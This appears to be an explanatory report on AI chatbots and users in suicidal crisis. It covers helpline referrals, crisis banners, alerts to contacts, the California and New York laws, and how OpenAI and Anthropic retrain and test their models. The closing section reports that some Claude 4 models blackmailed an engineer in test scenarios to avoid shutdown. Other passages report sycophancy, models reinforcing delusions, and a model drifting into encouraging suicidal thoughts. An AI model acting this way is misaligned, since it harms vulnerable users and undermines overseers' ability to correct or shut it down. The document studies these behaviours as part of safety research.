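A referral is meant to connect a chatbot user with another person, while break reminders and time caps can only separate her from the chatbot. Search engines have offered crisis numbers for more than a decade, and chatbot companies have adopted the practice. The model can write the number into its reply, a classifier can trigger a banner, or the company can alert someone the user knows.

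### How a referral reaches someone

Developers get a model to mention hotlines through post-training, the system prompt or both. Anthropic uses both for Claude. The model can fit the suggestion to what the user has just said without a separate detector, but it has to recognize the danger and get the number right. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), therapists reviewed how seven chatbots handled a suicidal user. Only three gave a specific phone number, and two of those gave it two messages after the user had indicated suicidal thoughts. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often got the details wrong.

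A banner avoids wrong phone numbers because its text comes from a maintained list. Claude's banner uses a directory of verified helplines in more than 170 countries, kept by the crisis-support company ThroughLine, and shows services for the user's location. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a separate classifier triggers the banner, so no banner appears if the classifier misses a crisis. The user can dismiss the banner, and after appearing once it does not reappear for about two hours, during which a conversation can get much worse. Anthropic sends nothing from the chat to the helpline, which protects the user's privacy but means they have to explain everything again to a stranger.

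An alert to someone the user knows doesn't require the user to call anyone. Parents who have linked their ChatGPT account to a teenager's may get an email, text message or push notification if the detection system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that parents can't read the conversations and receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe.

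In May 2026 OpenAI extended the idea to adults. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user names one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team reviews the case and aims to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up in a worrying way, without quotations from the chat.

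All of this has to be set up before the crisis. People with nobody to name can't use it, and those who do name someone may later be in conflict with that person. An hour is also a long time if the danger is immediate. Teenagers have an even narrower choice of contact. Zuromski and colleagues write that fear of parental notification is one reason young people avoid help, and ask how a chatbot could tell when involving a parent would itself be dangerous. The alerts can also fail to arrive, as they did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

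Still, an alert is the only one of these measures that would not have depended on Adam Raine picking up a phone.

### Two trials of persuading people to use a helpline

The first good evidence on automated referral came in 2019, before ChatGPT, from *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock. The trial ran on Koko, an app where users post about stressful situations and help one another. It tested whether a short automated exchange could persuade people in crisis to use the services the app had just shown them.

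Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions in August and September 2017. The trial covered the 1,580 whose posts Koko's classifiers and moderators later flagged as a possible crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. In the control version, users then carried on as usual. In the treatment version, Koko first asked how likely they were to use the services. The 21.8% who said "very likely" also carried on. The rest saw a menu of common worries and could tap one to read a few sentences about it. Those who feared that a helpline would send the police, for example, could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

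Koko followed up several hours later. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group, or one additional person for every 11 treated. But only 652 of the 1,580 answered, and people at high risk were slightly less likely to answer. If everyone who did not answer had used no service, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one additional person for every 23 treated.

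The outcome was also self-reported, and people may be more inclined to say they called if an app has just encouraged them to. About 41% of those who had told Koko they weren't in crisis later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some had denied a real crisis, but it could also mean that some of the reported use didn't happen. One of the three researchers, Robert Morris, co-founded Koko.

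*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) describes a Dutch trial that was inspired by this one and measured behavior directly. It ran on the website of 113, the national suicide prevention helpline, and randomly assigned 1,222 visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to contact the helpline. Half got general advice, and the others got a message that addressed their stated reason for not making contact and quoted counselors and someone who had sought help. At the end, everyone could press a button marked "helpline" or one marked "exit".

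Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who saw the tailored message pressed "helpline", compared with 35.7% of those who saw the general advice. The difference was not statistically significant, and the margin of error includes an increase of about four percentage points. The tailored message did make people say they were more likely to contact the helpline later. On a five-point scale, both groups started at about 2.4, and the tailored group rose to 2.78, compared with 2.55 for the general-advice group. This improvement in intentions without a clear increase in clicks is a reason to be cautious about the Koko result.

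The two trials also addressed different worries. The Dutch visitors most often held back because they thought their problems were not serious enough. Koko's users often gave a similar reason, but the researchers left it off the menu because they could not know whether a particular user was wrong, and saying so might have seemed dismissive. Both trials tested additions to a referral, and neither had a group that saw no crisis service, so neither measured the effect of showing the number alone.

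### Whether chatbot users make contact

No published study has tracked whether a chatbot's referral leads people to contact a helpline. Zuromski and colleagues found no research on whether young people use the resources that chatbots suggest. They work for Crisis Text Line, which receives such referrals, so they have both expertise and an interest in the question. Companies hold the data on clicks but have not published them. Anthropic publishes how often Claude's replies to suicidal users are appropriate, which includes whether they offer resources without being overbearing, but this does not measure what users do next.

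The closest evidence comes from *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which collected written survey accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, including those whose chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep.

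Nobody knows how many of the 53 received a referral, because the researchers chose not to ask for transcripts. Even if all of them had, and they were a random sample of such users, finding no contacts would not rule out a true contact rate of about 5%, which would produce that result roughly one time in 15. The sample was also not random, because these users had chosen a chatbot over other help, and more than half had never tried a helpline. Only four described active suicidal thoughts as the reason they turned to the chatbot.

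A hotline number may still do little for these users, because some chose a chatbot to avoid talking to a person. A third feared that a person would judge them, and about a quarter did not want to burden anyone.

After talking to the chatbot, 20% of survey respondents sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can serve as a bridge to human help. The survey had no comparison group, so some of these people might have sought help anyway. Also, 79% of respondents were satisfied with the chatbot, which suggests that people with bad experiences were less likely to take part. If the finding holds up, a chatbot may help more by asking "Who could you call tomorrow?" than by mentioning the hotline again.

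There is better evidence that helplines help callers. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (2026) found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. The studies measured distress in different ways, and people who call may be more ready for help than those who don't. PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* covers a study of the US crisis line as a whole. A chatbot company can't claim these benefits for its banner without showing that the banner leads people to call.

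Referral to a hotline also depends on someone answering. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in July 2026 that 988 had routed about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats to crisis centers between July 2022 and September 2025, and that call volume had risen by about 87%. 988 generally routes calls to a center near the caller, but it still routes texts by area code or zip code. A student at an out-of-state college who texts from a phone with a home area code may therefore reach a center in their home state.

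Suppose, using invented figures, that a classifier flags 80% of people in crisis, 10% of those who see the banner contact a helpline, and a counselor answers 90% of them. Out of 1,000 people in crisis, 72 would speak to a counselor. Improving the classifier to flag 95% would raise this to about 86, while doubling the share who contact a helpline would raise it to 144. The contact rate, which is unmeasured, limits the result most in this example, but developers have published far more about the classifier.

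### When a referral ends the conversation

A reply can contain the right hotline number and still leave a person feeling dismissed. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, measured one way this happens. They recruited 43 mental health professionals and trainees to play five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI.

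Each client sent seven messages, each introducing one known risk factor, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a history of self-harm. The order differed between clients. Participants put the messages into their own words, then recorded whether each reply recognized the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the user to seek help, named a specific resource, and invited the user to keep talking about the problem. This produced 829 labeled replies.

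Nearly all the replies expressed empathy and urged the client to seek support, and 41% named a specific resource. Only 14% invited the client to continue talking, and these invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client mentioned past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% in the first exchange to 0.8% in the seventh, while the model became more likely to acknowledge the danger. By the end, a typical reply was warm, recognized the risk and told the client to seek help, but didn't indicate that they could keep talking. Such a reply would still score well on a checklist that didn't include the invitation.

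The study can't show whether the added risk factors caused the decline, because every message added one and so risk rose with the length of the conversation. No client sent seven ordinary messages for comparison. Only the participant who prompted a reply judged it. Judd and colleagues tested one model, which is not among the most widely used, and caution that the rates may differ elsewhere. But they tested it without a crisis filter or banner, so the withdrawal came from the model's own disposition, and retraining that teaches a model to give referrals can also teach it to withdraw.

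Clinicians generally advise talking about suicide directly. Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking about suicide does not put the idea into someone's head and may reduce suicidal thoughts, and that treatments that address suicide directly work better than those that avoid it. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a method called QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), which organizations teach to the public. The helper asks whether the person is thinking of suicide and has a plan, persuades them to accept help, and then refers them to it. A hotline message that appears as soon as a classifier flags a word skips the first two steps. On K-Bench, models scored much lower on exploring risk than on clinical judgement, which suggests that they have the most room to improve on the questioning step.

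For the student who wrote that nobody would notice if she were gone, a reply in this spirit would ask directly whether she was thinking about suicide. It might then ask who could be with her tonight and suggest talking to the crisis line while that person was on the way. Clinicians often also help a patient write a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to keep dangerous items out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan. Claude's banner now links to a tool made by Koko, which has since become a nonprofit, for writing a safety plan in about five minutes.

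A clinician can also make the introduction herself, which is called a warm handoff. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than electronic referral for adolescents with depression or anxiety. Some chatbots now let a user contact a hotline from inside the chat, but Zuromski and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether outcomes improve when a chatbot hands a user directly to a counselor. Such a handoff would require that a counselor be free at that moment, and that clear rules set out who is responsible if none is.

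Inviting people in crisis to keep talking to a chatbot has risks. Unlike a therapist, a chatbot can't call an ambulance or see the person again in a few days. Zuromski and colleagues warn that a teenager who feels understood by a chatbot may put off telling anyone else. Longer conversations also give a poorly trained model more chances to fail. Giving a hotline number and then refusing to continue may be safer if the model handles crises badly, but it removes most of the value of a model that handles them well.

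### What California and New York require

Two US states legally require companion chatbots to refer users in crisis to help. Companion chatbots are, broadly, systems that simulate or sustain a humanlike relationship with a user. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's, SB 243, on 1 January 2026. Whether the laws cover a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT depends on how courts and regulators read the definitions.

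| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol | Must aim to prevent content about suicide or self-harm; the operator must publish its details | Must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Referral | To a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The same |
| Reminders | For known minors, at least every three hours: take a break, and the chatbot is not human | For all users, at the start and at least every three hours: the chatbot is not human |
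| Reporting | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by people who suffer harm from a violation | Civil penalties sought by the attorney general |

California requires operators to file an annual report that describes their protocols and states how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. It also requires them to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. Neither state requires operators to find out whether anyone followed a referral.

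Referral is well suited to a statutory requirement because compliance is easy to check. An investigator can type an explicit statement of suicidal intent, see whether a crisis number appears and keep a screenshot. The operator's logs can show how many referral notices it sent. Checking how a model tends to respond to users in crisis requires a large set of realistic conversations, each run several times, and a standard for grading the replies. Testers have to repeat this work when the developer updates the model.

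Graders also agree more about referrals. Judd and colleagues calculated how closely clinicians in an earlier study had agreed when applying the same five labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest, at 0.82, on whether a reply named a specific resource, and lowest, at 0.64, on whether it directly recognized the risk. In court, a company could contest a finding that its chatbot failed to recognize a risk much more easily than a finding that it left out a phone number.

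Operators might improve only what the state counts. California's total will rise if more users are in crisis, or if a classifier becomes more sensitive or raises more false alarms, and nobody will be able to tell which from the total alone. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Raine to help more than 100 times. If a company's count included referrals written by the model, one such user would add more than 100 to the annual total, whatever else the chatbot told him.

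California's duty to prevent harmful content also covers the rest of the reply, but it is harder to enforce for the same reason that a model's disposition is harder to check. A more informative report would not require reading anyone's messages. Claude's banner sends people to a dedicated version of ThroughLine's directory, so counting visits should be simple. Helplines could also ask callers what led them to call. Regulators could then compare the number of people who saw a referral with the number who acted on it.

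## Retraining the model

The OLMo-2 model in Judd and colleagues' study had learned from its training to express concern and recommend help, but it rarely invited the user to keep talking, which is also part of a good reply. A developer who retrains a model to handle crises therefore has to decide everything a good reply should do before changing any weights.

### From clinicians' judgments to new weights

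OpenAI divides the work into five steps: define the harms, measure how they arise, check the definitions with outside experts, change the model and the product, and measure again. In the first step, OpenAI writes guides, which it calls taxonomies, that list the signs of each kind of sensitive conversation and describe good and bad replies. The guide on emotional reliance, for instance, distinguishes people who simply enjoy the chatbot from those who may be giving up relationships, obligations or their own well-being for it.

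Clinicians help turn such guides into examples. OpenAI can call on nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries, and some of them wrote ideal replies for the October 2025 update. In one exchange that the company published, a frightened user says that aircraft are hovering over the house, stealing thoughts and inserting new ones. The retrained model acknowledges the fear but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It offers a breathing exercise, suggests talking to a friend, a doctor or 988, and invites the user to keep talking by asking what feels most frightening.

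Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its full training recipe, but the standard way to teach a model from examples is supervised fine-tuning. The training program gives the model a conversation and checks what probability it assigns to each fragment of the example reply. It then adjusts the weights to reduce this total:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first fragment of the example, p₂ the probability of the second, and so on. A fragment the model rated 90% likely adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it rated 1% likely adds about 4.6. Training therefore changes the model most where it would have written something else.

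A model uses the same weights to reply to every message, so training it on one set of conversations also changes its replies in similar ones. A model that has learned from many examples to ask about veiled hopelessness may do so when a student writes that nobody would notice if she were gone, even if no example used those words. The model can also generalize too far and start treating sad poems as emergencies.

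Writing ideal replies takes clinicians a long time, and judging replies is quicker. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same message, a scoring system rates them, and the training program makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores usually come from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of replies. If the reward model gives reply A a score of a and reply B a score of b, the usual formula for the chance that a person would prefer A is:

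P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

When the reward model gives two replies equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer the first. If the first scores two points higher, the chance is about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The model can then score far more replies than people could read.

The model learns whatever the scores reward, so it matters who supplied the judgments. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. A person in despair may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with them.

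Anthropic bases its rewards for conversations about suicide and self-harm on people's feedback about how Claude should act and on data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. Its in-house experts help decide which behavior to reward. ThroughLine, which supplies the helplines for Claude's banner, also advises on when and how Claude should respond. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), this advice goes to the training team so that Claude learns to respond with some nuance instead of refusing to engage or misreading the user.

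When Anthropic's staff find harmful replies in evaluations, they can change the reward model for the next round of training or rewrite the system prompt of a model already in use. OpenAI fills its tests with cases that earlier models tended to get wrong, because a test that a model nearly always passes can't measure further progress. A score of 80% on such a test therefore doesn't mean that 20% of ordinary conversations go badly.

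### Safe completions, deliberative alignment and character training

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given names to particular training methods, which differ mainly in where the examples and scores come from.

Older safety training taught models to sort requests into those they should answer and those they should refuse. This encourages a model to withdraw when a user asks a dangerous question because she is in danger. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, scores the model's reply instead of sorting the request. The reward is the reply's safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score.

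Suppose a user asks for information she could use to hurt herself, and each possible reply is scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and safety (the scores here are invented). A full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A reply that withholds the information, asks what has happened and helps her think of someone to call might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. The model learns to write the last kind of reply if the graders count support as helpful. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI kept using this method for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

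OpenAI trains its reasoning models with deliberative alignment, in which a model learns from examples of reasoning about written rules. An existing model first answers prompts that include the relevant safety rules, writing out how the rules apply before each answer. A second model, also given the rules, filters out poor answers. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answers without them. Finally, the new model goes through reinforcement learning, in which a judge model with access to the rules scores its answers.

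A model trained this way can apply a rule to situations its training examples didn't cover, but it may fail in situations the rules don't address. In October 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The new version is more explicit that models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress and should pay closer attention to indirect signs of self-harm risk.

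Anthropic's character training, which the company described in 2024, relies mostly on Claude's own judgments. Staff list the traits they want Claude to have, such as being honest while remaining warm. Claude then writes messages relevant to a trait, drafts several replies to each and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic trains a preference model, which works like a reward model, on these rankings and uses it to train Claude. Staff check the results, but they don't have to write or rank the replies.

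A broad trait can shape replies to messages that nobody anticipated when writing a rule. But Claude's rankings can't be better than its understanding of the trait, so if it mistakes agreement for warmth, the training will reinforce that mistake.

### OpenAI's results from October 2025

OpenAI compared the retrained GPT-5 with the August 2025 version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. Language models graded the replies against the company's guides. Separately, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and compared the new model with GPT-4o.

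| Area | August GPT-5: replies that met the guide | October GPT-5: replies that met the guide | Clinicians' count of undesired replies, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer |

In the automated tests, the biggest improvement came where the August model had done worst. The share of replies that fell short of the guide dropped from 73% to 8% for psychosis and mania, and from 23% to 9% for suicide and self-harm. The August model already did better on suicide and self-harm because OpenAI had worked on that area for years.

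The clinicians found a smaller improvement, with the new model giving 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o to users with signs of psychosis or mania. Part of the gap may come from the different baselines, since the automated test compared the new model with the August GPT-5 and the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. The gap may also come from the grading, since OpenAI used its guides both to train the model and to grade it automatically, while the clinicians used their own judgment.

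The clinicians also often disagreed with one another. Two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. If half the replies had been undesirable, guessing would have produced 50% agreement. Platformer took the disagreement as a sign that there is no settled view of what makes a good reply to someone in crisis. The disagreement is a problem for training as well as grading, because a reward model trained on conflicting verdicts has no consistent standard to learn from.

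OpenAI's estimated reductions of 65–80% in real use also call for some caution. The company credited the 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm to both the new model and added safeguards, so retraining may account for only part of it.

Later scores allow a comparison between this retraining and the router. OpenAI published them in November 2025 in the system card for GPT-5.1, the safety report released with the model, and added scores for GPT-5.2 a month later. Each score is the share of replies to difficult test conversations that did not break the company's rules.

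| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 0.251 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.995 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.915 | 0.955 |

On the mental health test, GPT-5 Thinking, the router's first announced destination, did better than the August version of Instant but still broke the rules in more than half the cases. The retrained Instant, which replies without long reasoning, did twice as well as GPT-5 Thinking. But GPT-5 Thinking did better on the two self-harm tests, scoring 0.959 and 0.979 compared with 0.893 and 0.943 for the retrained Instant.

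OpenAI's statement that Instant did "just as well" as Thinking on messages showing distress combined two different results. Instant, the new destination for these messages, was much safer than Thinking for a man with delusions but may have been slightly less safe for someone who wanted to hurt himself. The scores also support the view that training matters more than the amount of reasoning. GPT-5 Thinking had learned to reason about safety rules but probably had little training on delusions. By GPT-5.2, the reasoning model had nearly caught up.

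The gains did not fully carry over from one model to the next. GPT-5.1 Instant broke the mental health rules in 11.7% of cases, about twice as often as the version it replaced. GPT-5.2 Instant broke them in 0.5%.

### Anthropic's results from late 2025

Anthropic tests Claude without its system prompt to see what the model itself tends to do. The table gives the share of appropriate replies by Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and by three models released later that year. The first three rows cover suicide and self-harm.

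| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | – | 86% |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 36% | 73% | – | 91% |
| Continuing an older conversation: sycophancy | – | 16.5% | 37% | 10% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on single messages. Over several turns, Opus 4.1 handled 44% of the scenarios badly, compared with 14% for Opus 4.5. The longer test is harder because Claude has to ask clarifying questions, offer resources without pushing them, and avoid refusing or revealing too much. Anthropic thinks the newer models improved partly because they got better at acknowledging a user's beliefs without reinforcing them.

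For the third test, Anthropic had the new model pick up partway through real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, some of them poor, and the new model read these as its own. Opus 4.1 did much worse here than in the ordinary multi-turn test, while Opus 4.5 did about as well in both. That fits Nicholls and colleagues' finding that a long, bad history did not make Opus 4.5's replies riskier.

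The sycophancy test used the same technique, but the results were very different. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, and Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic attributes these results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this in Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5 was also blunter than Opus 4.5 in Sterna and colleagues' experiment.

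Opus 4.5 was not necessarily sycophantic in the other 90% of cases, since some of the conversations may have needed little correction. Anthropic did not select ones in which an older model had gone wrong, as it apparently did for the suicide and self-harm test. In another test, one Claude model played a user over dozens of exchanges and a second graded the transcript. All three newer models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. Opus 4.5 may be good at avoiding sycophancy from the start but poor at reversing it in a conversation already full of it. A user who has been talking to an older model for weeks, and then gets a new one in the same chat, needs a model that can reverse it.

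Claude models trained to be careful with people in crisis still rarely refused harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.075% of these requests, and Haiku 4.5 refused none.

### The 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI ran these tests with and without safety signals from earlier conversations and reports significant gains on all of them. Across OpenAI's difficult safety tests as a whole, Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusing fewer harmless requests and adding fewer judgmental caveats. Improving on both at once matters because a developer can make a model look safer by having it refuse more.

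Astra's protections for teenagers also became part of its post-training. When the model has information that a user is, or probably is, under 18, it applies stricter limits on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and it does not present itself as a substitute for other people. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's teen safety tests, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders. The trained behavior still depends on OpenAI's age estimate, a system outside the model, so a teenager misclassified as an adult may get the adult limits.

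*Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a public test that OpenAI built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Earlier tests mostly covered emergencies, and this one adds everyday stress, difficult relationships and people supporting someone else. A model trained only on emergencies may learn to treat every unhappy user as if they were in crisis.

Anthropic's 2026 results are more uneven. An outside summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 8*, gives the model 94% on multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. The summary attributes the improvement to updated graders, which check for crisis referral and for how the model presents its own role, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better replies. Because the graders changed, the 64% also doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.5,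 which scored 86% on the earlier version of the test.

Two months later, in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed somewhat in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai and said it was working on a fix in training. The prompt change was faster, but it protected only people who used Anthropic's own product.

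A model that regresses from earlier Claude models can still do well by other standards. Fable 5, for example, had the highest combined-risk score on K-Bench. Later cards describe similar trade-offs. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 about as safe as Opus 4.8 but said that its replies in some harm-reduction conversations were too long and detailed. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. The system prompt again improved the model's behavior on claude.ai.

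Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the broadest outside test in August 2026. The lab simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models released since May 2024. Language models graded the conversations for 14 kinds of behavior, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

In Transluce's tests, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69–82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in about 2–36% and almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The Opus 4 result is striking because Anthropic had considered its close successor, Opus 4.1, to have very low rates of sycophancy. Transluce designed its simulated users to be difficult, so the percentages don't measure how often this happened to real people, but they do suggest that the earlier standard was too lenient.

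Many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a task. Recent models will still help with a story when its details suggest that the user is writing about his own suicide, and in a few conversations they helped write farewell notes. Training a model to complete any task it is given may conflict in these cases with training it to notice why someone is asking.

Transluce also found that, apart from crisis banners, the companies' chatbot apps were not generally safer than the same models accessed through developer interfaces, so most of the improvement since GPT-4o probably came from the models themselves. This seems at odds with Anthropic's reports that its system prompt corrected several problems, although a result across several companies' products can hide an improvement in one of them. The comparison is less certain for the older models because Transluce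 could test GPT-4o only through the developer interface, not in ChatGPT as people had used it.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o

A retrained model helps only the people who use it. The October 2025 update changed GPT-5, so users who stayed with GPT-4o benefited only when the router detected a sensitive message and switched them to GPT-5.

Withdrawing a model moves its users to one with a different disposition. After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, former GPT-4o users got replies from a safer model without relying on a detector. Judging by Transluce's figures, the change was large for users with delusions.

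It also took away everything people had liked about the old model, including the voice some had relied on for months. OpenAI had first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored the old model for paying subscribers within days after they protested. Withdrawing GPT-4o posed the greatest risk to users who had grown strongly attached to it, even though they could also benefit most from a model that affirmed them less. OpenAI's guide on emotional reliance treats exclusive attachment to a chatbot as a warning sign, so the company had reason to expect that the withdrawal would distress some of them.

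OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but developers could still use the model through its API when Transluce published its results in August 2026. An app built on GPT-4o would have kept the old disposition.

### Limiting activations without changing the weights

Retraining relies on the model keeping the character its developer gave it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that a model can drift from this character during a conversation, and tested a way to keep it in character without changing its weights.

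While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. These depend on the text, while the model's weights stay the same across conversations. Lu and colleagues looked for a pattern in the activations that would show whether a model was acting as the helpful assistant it had learned to be in post-training or as some other character.

Researchers had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and prophet. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which made 1,200 replies. The researchers averaged the activations from the replies in which the model had taken on the role, and did the same for replies in which it behaved normally. They then subtracted the average across the roles from the normal average to get a direction they call the Assistant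 Axis. The further the activations lie along it, the more the model is behaving normally.

When the researchers pushed activations slightly away from the assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily. A stronger push often made them write in a mystical, theatrical style. Coding questions and requests for instructions kept the models near their usual position, while emotional disclosures and questions about their own nature moved them away from it.

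In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted further from its usual character turn by turn and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Such drift may help explain why safety weakens in long conversations, alongside the causes other researchers have tested. GPT-4o was not in the study, but its claim to Lee that it was "an emergent mind" resembles the style the researchers deliberately produced.

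Their remedy, called activation capping, sets a limit on how far the activations can move. Let h be the activations at one layer, v the direction of the axis with length 1, and p the position of h along v. If p falls below a chosen floor f, the software replaces h with:

h + (f − p) × v

For example, if the floor is 10 and the position has dropped to 4, the software adds 6 units along the axis and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. If the position is 10 or higher, it does nothing. Lu and colleagues report that capping made harmful or bizarre replies less frequent without reducing the models' abilities, and that it mitigated the harmful turn in the conversation with Llama.

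Capping is a borderline case between the two kinds of fix. It counts as an external guardrail because it leaves the weights unchanged and the old behavior returns when someone switches it off, but it works inside the model's calculations and changes the reply as the model writes it. It needs no classifier to recognize a crisis, because it responds to a change in the model rather than to what the user has said, so it could act in a conversation that a filter would not flag. Using it requires access to the activations, which companies lack if they reach a model only through another company's interface.

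Capping also can't make a model better than its usual character. If the assistant tends to give a hotline number and withdraw, or to agree too readily, capping will hold it to that behavior. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend both building a good character and keeping the model close to it. They found that post-training ties models only loosely to their character, and suggest looking for training methods that tie them to it more firmly, which would put the protection into the weights.

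## Whether retrained behavior lasts, and what tests can show

Developers retrain a model on one limited set of conversations and test it on another. If the two sets are very similar, a high score may mean that the model's disposition has changed, or only that it now handles one kind of prompt well.

Anthropic ran into this problem while trying to fix a different kind of misbehavior. In invented workplace dilemmas, some Claude 4 models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude on similar dilemmas. About 10,000 examples of good behavior cut the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, while examples in which Claude also discussed its values cut it to about 3%. But training on scenarios that resembled the test did not reduce misbehavior in a separate, broader audit.

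Another set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked better. Training on them improved results on the original test as much as the earlier set did, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and improved audit results more. Because these conversations looked so unlike the test, the gain is better evidence of a changed disposition. In related experiments, such gains also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

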